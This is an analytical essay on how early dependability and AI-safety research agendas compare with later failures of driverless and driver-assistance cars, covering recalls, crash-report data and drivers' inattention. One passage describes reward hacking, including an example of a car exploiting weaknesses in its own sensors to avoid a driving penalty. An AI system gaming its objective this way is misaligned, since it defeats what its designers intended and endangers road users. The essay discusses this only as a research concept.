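# How well early dependability research anticipated the failures of deployed self-driving and driver-assistance systems

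## The early agendas, the vehicles and the regulators

In automated driving, software does some or all of the driving in place of a person. The software uses data from cameras, radar and, in many vehicles, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It identifies what surrounds the car, predicts what other road users will do, and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Since the mid-2010s, developers have built much of this software by machine learning. For example, they train a neural network on a large collection of labelled images instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Such a network can be very accurate on average and still fail on a particular input for reasons nobody can find by reading its code. This made work harder for safety engineers, who were used to arguing that a product is acceptably safe before it goes on sale.

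Between 2016 and 2019, safety engineers and machine-learning researchers published papers on what could go wrong. Most of these early agendas appeared before driverless taxis carried many paying passengers, so they can serve as forecasts. US regulators and accident investigators have since built up a public record of what did go wrong. This section explains the terms needed to compare the two, starting with the vehicles.

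### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, based on who is responsible for which part of driving. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, while the human driver must watch the road and supervise the whole time. Here, "driver assistance" means a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise.

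From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task, including monitoring the road, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still prompt a person in the driving seat to take over. If a Level 4 system cannot continue, it has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition without relying on a person, usually by stopping. Waymo's robotaxis work at Level 4. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could, but nobody sells one.

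Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed and approved it. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, day and night, but not in snow. The levels do not measure how well a system drives. A Level 2 car that drives for an hour without any correction from its driver is still a Level 2 car, because the driver was responsible throughout.

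### From fault to failure

Dependability is the engineering field concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a system. Its standard vocabulary comes from a 2004 paper by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They treated dependability as a combination of availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. They also distinguished three terms that are often used interchangeably in ordinary speech. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the proven or supposed cause of an error.

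A training set might include no wheelchair users at night. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If a wheelchair user then crosses an unlit road and the car's internal picture shows an empty lane, that picture is an error. If the planning software acts on it and does not brake, the car has failed. The chain repeats, because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 paper by McAllister, Gal and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, described driving software in much this way, as a pipeline from sensors to motors along which a wrong output travels. A forecaster can predict the failure at the end of such a chain without knowing the fault that starts it.

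Engineers justify their trust in a system with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe the general form, an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, an argument that justifies them, and evidence that supports the argument. They also want the people who write these cases to consider counterclaims explicitly. Many safety cases are structured as trees, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and test results or analyses at the tips. Engineers draw these trees in Goal Structuring Notation.

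### Two standards for two kinds of danger

The main safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles is ISO 26262, first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the hazards a function could create and rate each one. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains that the rating combines how often the car is exposed to the situation, how well the driver could control it, and how severe the outcome might be. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Level D has the strictest requirements for development and testing, while anything rated below A needs only ordinary quality management.

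The standard combines the ratings in a table, which gives the same result as adding them. Severity scores 1 to 3, exposure 1 to 4, and difficulty of control 1 to 3. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Steering that locks at motorway speed would score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for difficulty of control, for a total of 10 and a level of ASIL D. If most drivers could recover, the control score would drop to 2 and the level to C. The level therefore depends partly on the human driver, and without one, car makers lose a reduction they had long relied on.

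A second difficulty is that ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning ...", as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) pointed out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. This definition excludes dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as when a driver overestimates the automation and stops watching the road, or when a camera works to specification but cannot make out a white lorry against a bright sky.

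ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF), covers this second area. It appeared as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It addresses harm from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a sensor or algorithm can do even when working perfectly, and from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for the unknown hazardous scenarios, then reduce the risk from all the hazardous ones. ISO's committees were drafting the standard while the early agendas were coming out, and they had driver assistance in mind more than driverless cars.

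Neither standard was compulsory in the United States during those years, and no federal rule required companies to show anyone a safety case.

### The agendas from safety engineering

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Wagner of the company Edge Case Research published *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* in 2016. Their starting point was the V model, the usual plan for developing safety-critical software. Down the left side of the V, engineers refine requirements into designs and then code; up the right side, they test each layer against the specification opposite. Koopman and Wagner asked where this plan breaks for a car without a driver, and named five areas:

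- the driver is out of the loop and cannot rescue the system;
- the requirements are too complex to write down in full;
- the algorithms are non-deterministic, so the same test can give different results;
- the software learns by induction from examples;
- the car has to be fail-operational, able to keep working in some form after a component fails.

They suggested that companies start in easy conditions and add harder ones in stages, pair each complicated function with a simple monitor that can shut it down, and inject faults to see how the system responds.

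Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo examined ISO 26262 and found five places where machine learning does not fit. The most fundamental is the V model's assumption that engineers can specify each component completely and check it against that specification. A training set is a sample, so it is inherently incomplete, and it is far from clear what a complete specification of "pedestrian" would be. They also checked which of the standard's software techniques apply to a trained model. Part 6 of the standard has 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and about 40 per cent of those 34 did not apply at all. A rule against reusing variable names, for instance, has no counterpart in a neural network. They advised keeping machine learning inside bounded components and not encouraging "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images straight into steering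 commands.

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) sketches the missing safety case for a neural network that detects objects in camera images. The top claim is that the remaining risk from the network's functional insufficiencies is acceptable. Five narrower claims support it, each that a known cause of trouble has been addressed. For example, one is that the training data reflect the driving environment, and another is that the network tolerates a change of camera lens or mounting height.

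The most technical work came from fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) showed why a standard measure of test coverage, which counts how many of a program's branching decisions the tests have exercised, is meaningless for neural networks. Networks built from one common type of artificial neuron have no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage, while with another type every neuron is a branch and the number of combinations grows exponentially. They proposed replacing testing with mathematical proof and tried this on networks that suggest motorway manoeuvres, each with 84 input variables. They wanted to prove that a network never proposes a fast move to the left when another car is there. They trained several networks on the same data, and only some of them could guarantee this.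 Computing the worst case took between 5 seconds and nearly 4 hours. For the largest network the solver ran out of time, although it could still prove a looser limit of 3 metres per second.

The institute's later papers turned these ideas into tools. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposed measures of robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) attached such measures to the branches of a safety case, from data collection to operation, and Audi used a proprietary version of the kit on a Level 3 motorway component. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) surveyed ways to design a whole vehicle so that one faulty component does not determine what the vehicle does. These included varied redundancy, combining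 information from several sources, and monitors that run while the car drives.

Borg and colleagues, whose project included Volvo's car and truck businesses, held six workshops, traced 64 papers through chains of citations, and surveyed 49 engineers and managers in safety-critical industries in the summer of 2017. Of the 49, 29 rated robustness an extremely important challenge, and only 10 thought their own organisation was well prepared for routine checking of safety-critical machine learning. Adversarial attacks, which use inputs deliberately altered to fool a network, seemed slightly less urgent to them than the other challenges listed. None of the solutions in the 64 papers addressed writing requirements or integrating learned and conventional components. The survey used a convenience sample of mostly European respondents, none of whom described themselves as machine-learning experts,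 so it records safety practitioners' concerns but is weak evidence that those concerns were the right ones.

The last document in this group is *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, which Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Gareth Fletcher published in 2019. They applied the three parts of an assurance case (claims, arguments and evidence) to autonomous systems that learn, and looked for places where one of the three was missing.

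### The agendas from machine learning

The machine-learning researchers began from the mathematics of learning, and cars were one possible application among many. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, which leads to negative side effects or to reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, a problem called scalable oversight. Or the objective is fine and the learning goes wrong, through dangerous exploration or through distributional shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use.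 The paper's running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, or use methods it learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, had taken up the question some months earlier at IBM. Most machine learning seeks a function *h* that minimises the average loss over *m* training examples:

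(1/*m*) × [*L*(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*h*(*xₘ*), *yₘ*)]

Here *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer, and *L* the penalty for the gap between the answer and the prediction. As *m* grows, this average approaches the true expected loss, provided the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet. Varshney listed the ways that guarantee falls short of safety. The examples may come from a different distribution. Even if they do not, rare regions may contain no examples, so the function's behaviour there depends on the assumptions built into the method. A guarantee about averages offers little to a person in a particular case. *L* also normally measures prediction error, not injury. Varshney therefore defined safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they are not.

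Varshney borrowed four strategies from safety engineering: designing the hazard out, keeping a reserve margin, failing safely, and using procedural safeguards such as audits. The paper's high-stakes examples are medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. A longer paper later that year, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), extended the analysis to cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery controlled by computers.

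Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, belong with this group only loosely. They work in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and they drew their examples from driving. A proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise statement of the property to establish. All three are hard to supply for a learned system in city traffic. Nobody can list every variable that matters at rush hour, and there is no formal specification of a human being for an object detector to satisfy. To get around this, they specified the behavior of the car instead of the network, for example by requiring that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while moving.

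McAllister and colleagues proposed that each component report the uncertainty in its output and pass it on, so that later components can act with due caution. They grouped the open problems under safety, interpretability and compliance, and argued that passengers must also feel safe before they will trust a self-driving car.

| Authors | Year | Audience | Problems listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
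| Koopman and Wagner | 2016 | Automotive safety engineers | Driver out of the loop; complex requirements; non-deterministic algorithms; inductive learning; fail-operational design |
| Salay and colleagues | 2017 | Users of ISO 26262 | New hazards without malfunction; faults specific to learning; training sets in place of specifications; end-to-end learning; techniques that do not transfer |
| Burton and colleagues | 2017 | Computer safety conference | Unrepresentative training data; distributional shift; inconsistent behaviour, including on adversarial inputs; differences between training and in-car platforms; changes to the surrounding system |
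| Cheng and colleagues | 2017–2019 | Design automation and formal methods researchers | Opaque networks; coverage tests that lose their meaning; specifications hidden in data; inputs unlike the training data |
| Borg and colleagues | 2018 | Automotive software engineers | State-space explosion; robustness; systems engineering; transparency; requirements; test specification; adversarial attacks |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | 2019 | General computing readers | Gaps in the claims, arguments and evidence for systems that learn |
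| Varshney | 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Mismatched or sparse training data; reliance on averages; losses that ignore human cost |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Side effects; reward hacking; scalable oversight; unsafe exploration; distributional shift |
| Seshia and colleagues | 2016, revised 2017 | Formal methods and AI researchers | Modelling the environment; specification; modelling systems that learn; tools for testing and proof; correct-by-construction design |
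| McAllister and colleagues | 2017 | General AI conference | Errors that travel down the pipeline; interpretability; compliance |

### Who read whom

The safety engineers read the machine-learning papers. Salay and colleagues cited Koopman and Wagner, Varshney, and Amodei and colleagues, and they illustrated reward hacking with a car that exploits weaknesses in its own sensors to avoid a penalty for driving too close. Burton and colleagues cited Amodei and Varshney, but not Koopman and Wagner, whose subject was much closer to their own. There is less evidence of citation in the other direction. The 2017 revision of Seshia and colleagues' paper has 74 references, which include Amodei and colleagues but not Koopman and Wagner. Amodei and colleagues did mention the cyber-physical systems community and praised its verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system. They also observed that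 its work had not focused much on modern machine learning, which was fair in June 2016 but out of date within about a year.

How well the two lists fitted together is debatable. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety research naturally extends older practice in technological and systems safety. But Borg and colleagues, who had planned to sort the engineering literature's challenges by Amodei's categories and its solutions by Varshney's, found that neither scheme could cover it and had to build their own. Their scheme lists the Amodei paper only under robustness. The two lists did overlap, but only on training data that do not match the road and objects that nobody can fully specify.

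Burton and colleagues took the distributional shift problem in their safety case from Amodei and colleagues, so its presence in both documents is weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

### What the regulators can do

In the United States the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, a division that made more sense when every vehicle had a driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards but does not approve models before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA acts mostly after sale, when it can demand documents and data, investigate suspected defects, order recalls and seek civil penalties. Since 2021 it has also had a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or ADSs, though it has since loosened some of the order's terms.

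A defect investigation usually starts with a pattern in drivers' complaints, crash reports or manufacturers' data. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation then opens a preliminary evaluation. It asks the manufacturer for information and either closes the investigation or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, in which staff may run tests, inspect vehicles and compare similar models. If the evidence points to a safety defect, the agency asks for a recall. A manufacturer that refuses faces a formal decision, a public meeting and possibly an order, which it can fight in court, though few cases reach a formal decision. A company may declare a recall at any stage, and it must notify the agency within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. The repair is free to the owner, and for driving software it is usually an over-the-air update. If crashes or complaints continue, NHTSA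 can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy worked.

The evidence from these stages varies in strength. The notice that opens a preliminary evaluation records a suspicion. A recall report contains the manufacturer's account of the defect, which has legal weight but may be brief about causes. A company can also file a recall report while stating that it disagrees with the agency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates individual crashes in depth, with subpoenas if necessary. It publishes its evidence, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, which the recipients may decline. It cannot order a recall, write a rule or fine anyone, and it takes on only a few road crashes a year. Its reports are generally the best source on how a failure came about.

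California matters because so many companies test and operate there. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing an ADS with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permits, so it can take a fleet off the road much faster than a federal defect case could. Its testing rules, dating from 2014, required companies to report collisions and to file yearly counts of disengagements, which are times when a human or the system ended automated control. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Level 2 systems need no DMV permit, since the law treats the person at the wheel as the driver. The DMV has only indirect power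 over these systems, because it licenses manufacturers and dealers and can act against a licence holder whose advertising misleads buyers about what a car can do.

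## How to judge whether a warning foresaw a failure

The early agendas list dozens of dangers, and the record of crashes and recalls is long, so anyone who compares the two will find resemblances. Some of these reflect real foresight, while others only reflect the length of the list. To tell them apart, the same three questions apply to every warning:

- Did the authors name the kind of danger that later occurred? If so, the warning is a hazard match.
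- Did they name the causal route by which it came about? If so, it is a mechanism match.
- Did they give a frequency, a date or a place that could have proved wrong?

Suppose an engineer had written in 2016 that self-driving cars would hit pedestrians. Every later collision with a pedestrian would be a hazard match. If the engineer had written that a detector trained mostly on daytime images would miss people in dark clothes at night, and investigators later traced a death to that weakness, the warning would be a mechanism match as well. If the engineer had also estimated one such collision per million miles of night driving, a fleet that drove 20 million miles at night without one would have refuted the estimate.

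The mechanism question needs two restrictions, or almost any warning will pass. First, the published work must describe how the failure would happen, and a reader who has seen the accident report may not fill in missing steps. Second, the description must rule out some failures. "The software will meet a situation its designers did not expect" does not count, because it fits nearly every failure of a self-driving car.

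Testers can still use a hazard match to decide which situations to stage, but it gives developers little idea of which part of the system to change.

### Long lists and hindsight

A long enough list of dangers will almost certainly include one that occurs. Suppose an agenda names 20 dangers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of occurring at least once in the next decade. The chance that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With a large fleet, even a single warning is nearly certain to come true if it only says that something will happen eventually. If a danger arises on average once in 10 million miles, the chance that a fleet meets it at least once in 50 million miles is 1 − *e*⁻⁵, or more than 99 per cent.

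Anyone judging a research agenda's foresight also has to count the warnings that matched no failure. Suppose ten kinds of failure occur. One agenda contains 60 warnings and matches nine of the ten, while another contains 12 warnings and matches six. The longer agenda looks better if we check only how many of the failures each one predicted. But 51 of its 60 warnings matched no failure, compared with 6 of 12 for the shorter one. A developer who could work on only a dozen dangers would have done better with the shorter list.

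Hindsight makes matches between warnings and failures look more impressive than they are. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The best-known experiments on it come from a 1975 paper, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four read a false one.

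Fischhoff compared these ratings for 24 reported outcomes across all the events and groups. In all 24, people who thought they knew the ending rated it as more likely than people who did not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The Gurkhas never won, but people who believed they had put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among people who had not been given an ending. Believing in an ending also changed which facts seemed important. Readers who thought the British had won gave much more weight to a remark about British officers learning caution than did readers who thought the Gurkhas had won.

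Telling people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as though they did not know it, the average gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of others who had not known the ending, the gap was 8.7 points. Someone who reads a 2016 paper after a 2026 crash and tries to judge what the paper anticipated is in much the same position.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists three. Chen and colleagues found hindsight bias in 2021 among 890 participants, with a moderate effect (a standardised difference of 0.60), but studies from 2024 and 2025 failed to reproduce it. This evidence justifies precautions, but not treating 10.8 points as a standard correction. The easiest precaution is to write down what a warning predicts, in its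 own terms, before reading about the accident.

### Warnings that no incident followed

A predicted danger may be missing from the record because the prediction was wrong or because someone heeded the warning. Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 because storms were coming (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). While the pause lasts, no Waymo robotaxi can carry a passenger into a flooded street there. Anyone who later counts such incidents will find none for those days and might conclude that the danger was small, even if many streets flooded.

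This argument is easy to abuse, because anyone defending a failed forecast can say that somebody must have heeded it. Whoever claims that a warning worked should therefore have to show a specific measure, such as a design change or a restriction on where cars may drive, and some evidence that the danger prompted it. Waymo's pause meets this test, although the company was responding to flooding the week before and not to a paper from 2016. Without such evidence, we can't tell whether a warning with no incident worked.

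### A flooded road in San Antonio

Koopman and Wagner, in their 2016 paper on testing, listed flooding among the exceptions the software would have to handle. Ten years later, on 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026), and nobody was hurt.

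Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, and on 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing a permanent remedy on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

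Koopman and Wagner's 2016 list is only a hazard match for this failure. It includes flooding but not the mechanism, which was a correct detection followed by a wrong decision. According to Waymo's filing, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects floodwater. Nothing in the list would have suggested this behavior, or that it would occur on faster roads in particular. The list also gave no frequency, date or place for flooding.

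A mechanism match would require a more specific warning. For example, someone might have warned that planning software avoids sudden stops on fast roads, where a car behind could hit the vehicle, and so may slow down for an obstacle when it should stop. This example is hypothetical, since Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its filing. The Next Web reported that the decision system had no hard-stop condition for water in its path. That may be correct, but Waymo did not state it in the filing.

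Koopman and Wagner also warned that the requirements for a driverless car are too complex to write down in full. This warning is too broad to count as foresight, because almost any wrong decision by a car can be redescribed as a missing requirement. Still, there is some merit in applying it here, since nobody wrote a rule for stopping at deep water, if The Next Web is right. The warning is also probably closer to what Koopman and Wagner cared about than a forecast of floods.

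McAllister and colleagues have a slightly better claim to have foreseen the failure. They wanted each component to pass its uncertainty on to the next, and the San Antonio car's software evidently had some uncertainty about whether the car could cross the water. But there is no evidence that this uncertainty failed to reach the planning software. The car slowed down, which suggests that the planner accounted for the water to some extent but still produced a bad plan.

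Later floods show how easily a warning can match a hazard. In May 2026 robotaxis got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta, even though the interim remedy was in place. Waymo said the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out (AJC, 2026). One passenger's car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. The interim remedy relied on knowing when and where flooding was likely, so it could fail if a storm caused flooding that had not been forecast in time. The San Antonio failure happened in a different way.

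In San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from the manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get round it, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* passage quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A warning that mentioned only "flooding" would match both this failure and the one in San Antonio, even though the San Antonio car drove into water when it should have stopped and this one stopped when it should have found a way round.

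### What the crash reports can show

Recall filings cover only the defects that manufacturers have acknowledged. For individual crashes, the broadest federal source is NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. The latest of its three amendments, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end and the consequences were serious enough. The severity threshold is lower for an ADS than for driver assistance.

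| What happened | Level 2 system engaged | ADS engaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An air bag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
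| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Smaller damage, where the ADS vehicle crashed alone or hit another vehicle or object | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| The car stopped in traffic and no impact followed | No report | No report |

The last row matters because several early agendas dealt with what a car does when it cannot continue. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour appears in the data only if it contributes to one. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it must learn of them from other sources, such as complaints or news reports.

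The federal data also lack the information needed to calculate crash rates, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a rate of 2 per million, while a company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has a rate five times as high. Yet the first company looks four times worse in the federal data. A warning that predicted how often a failure would occur therefore cannot be checked against these reports alone.

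Even the raw counts depend on how much a manufacturer knows. A robotaxi company usually receives detailed data soon after a crash. A maker of driver assistance may have cars that record little and transmit less, so it might learn of a crash only if the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better telemetry, and that the data should not be treated as representative of all crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance for July 2026, four of them fatal. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, so a rival with fewer reports may have safer cars, fewer cars or poorer information. Even with good telemetry, a count may be incomplete, as the gaps in Tesla's data labelling show.

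Comparisons over time have similar problems. The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reporting by different companies, so a lower count after June 2025 does not necessarily mean there were fewer crashes. Companies have also sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS or the reverse, and NHTSA is still correcting these entries. Companies have to report crashes before they have verified the details, so the first version of a report may be wrong.

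Redactions in crash reports hinder the search for mechanisms most. A company may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report as confidential business information: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. The remaining fields, such as the type of road and the object hit, are often enough to establish a hazard match. But the narrative would normally describe how the crash came about, and the domain field would show whether the car was somewhere it was not designed to drive.

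Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports continuing the data collection but objects to these redactions, particularly of the narrative. Recent cases support the objection. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, described Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, but Tesla had redacted the reasons. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in the federal filings and had the same difficulty explaining them. For crashes like these, the answer to the mechanism question should be "unknown" until an investigator publishes more, because scoring them as misses would penalise early research for information a company withheld.

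Recall counts need even more care, because they depend on how a company finds its defects and who owns the cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet and records what its cars do, so it learned of the San Antonio event at once. It changed how every affected car operated that day and filed a recall over this single incident, in which nobody was hurt. Since all the cars run closely related software, the recall covered all of them. In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls on one day, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The three recalls add up to 12,767 recalled vehicles, from a fleet about a third that size. A carmaker that sells its cars to the public and records little of what they do could have the same flaw for years without filing a recall.

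## Drivers who stop supervising driver assistance

A driver using a Level 2 system has to notice its mistakes as they develop, often without any alert, and take over in time to correct them. Psychologists knew well before anyone sold cars with these systems that people do this badly, and they had a good explanation for it.

### Why supervision fails

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. He had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Watching a car steer itself along a quiet highway is a similar task, because the driver almost never has to respond to anything.

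Drivers also trust a system more with each uneventful mile. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles on average. A driver who covers 1,000 miles in the first month has a 90 per cent chance (*e*^−0.1) of seeing no such mistake, and may reasonably conclude that the system drives safely. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, that chance rises to 99 per cent. The driver then has even less reason to watch, although each remaining mistake is just as dangerous.

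Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this effect in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was monitoring did well, so the lapses seem to depend on having something else to attend to, as a driver with a phone usually does.

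A driver who has stopped supervising also needs time to take over. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres per second. Suppose a stationary lorry comes into view five seconds ahead, or 156 metres away. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 70 metres to stop. An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops with about 40 metres to spare. A driver who needs 4 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake hits the lorry at about 52 mph.

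Four seconds is not especially slow. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in a non-emergency. But a Level 2 car that has not detected the lorry cannot issue such a request.

### From control rooms to cars

Lisanne Bainbridge set out most of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could automate. Operators must watch for rare failures, which people cannot do well for long. They must also take manual control in abnormal conditions, which demand the most skill, after automation has deprived them of practice.

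In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Victor Riley separated the operator's part in such failures from the designer's. They called it misuse when a person relies too much on automation and so fails to monitor it, and abuse when designers automate a function without due regard for its effect on the people working with it. Tesla's critics and lawyers have since argued over much the same distinction.

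*The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) applied these ideas to cars and compared drivers with airline pilots. Pilots train for years and usually have minutes to deal with a problem, while drivers get little training and may have only seconds. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) proposed working towards minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars.

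At least one company had already acted on the danger. Google tested a highway driver-assistance system on its own employees in about 2013, and cameras recorded them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2017 that the company had dropped the product for this reason and concentrated on cars that needed no supervision. He attributed the decision to Google's own footage, not to the research literature.

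### What the early agendas said about the driver

Koopman and Wagner explicitly left out semi-automated systems to address fully driverless ones, so their paper contains no predictions about drivers who are present but have stopped watching.

Amodei and colleagues discussed human oversight mainly as something that takes too much time and money to provide often. When writing about exploration, they also noted that a system might act too fast for a person to judge its actions, which resembles the problem of takeover time. But they did not suggest that an overseer might stop paying attention because the system had worked well for months.

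Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied Amodei's categories to two fatal crashes, a Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, and an Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test operator was looking at a phone. They put both under safe exploration because the companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. That category fits Williston poorly, since the exploration problem concerns a system that tries out actions in order to learn, and the Tesla was not doing that. But Raji and Dobbe were right that the categories omit whether a human is ready to intervene. The Tesla driver could have interrupted the system at any moment, which is the safety mechanism that theorists recommend, but he was not ready to do so.

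One of Varshney's methods for failing safely is a reject option, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low and a human examines the case instead. This works for a loan application, which can wait for review. Varshney's 2016 paper did not consider how the human's readiness might decline if they rarely had to step in.

Burton and colleagues wrote about highly automated driving, and none of the five supporting claims in their safety case concerns a driver's attention. The fortiss papers don't cover the driver either, because they are about the neural network.

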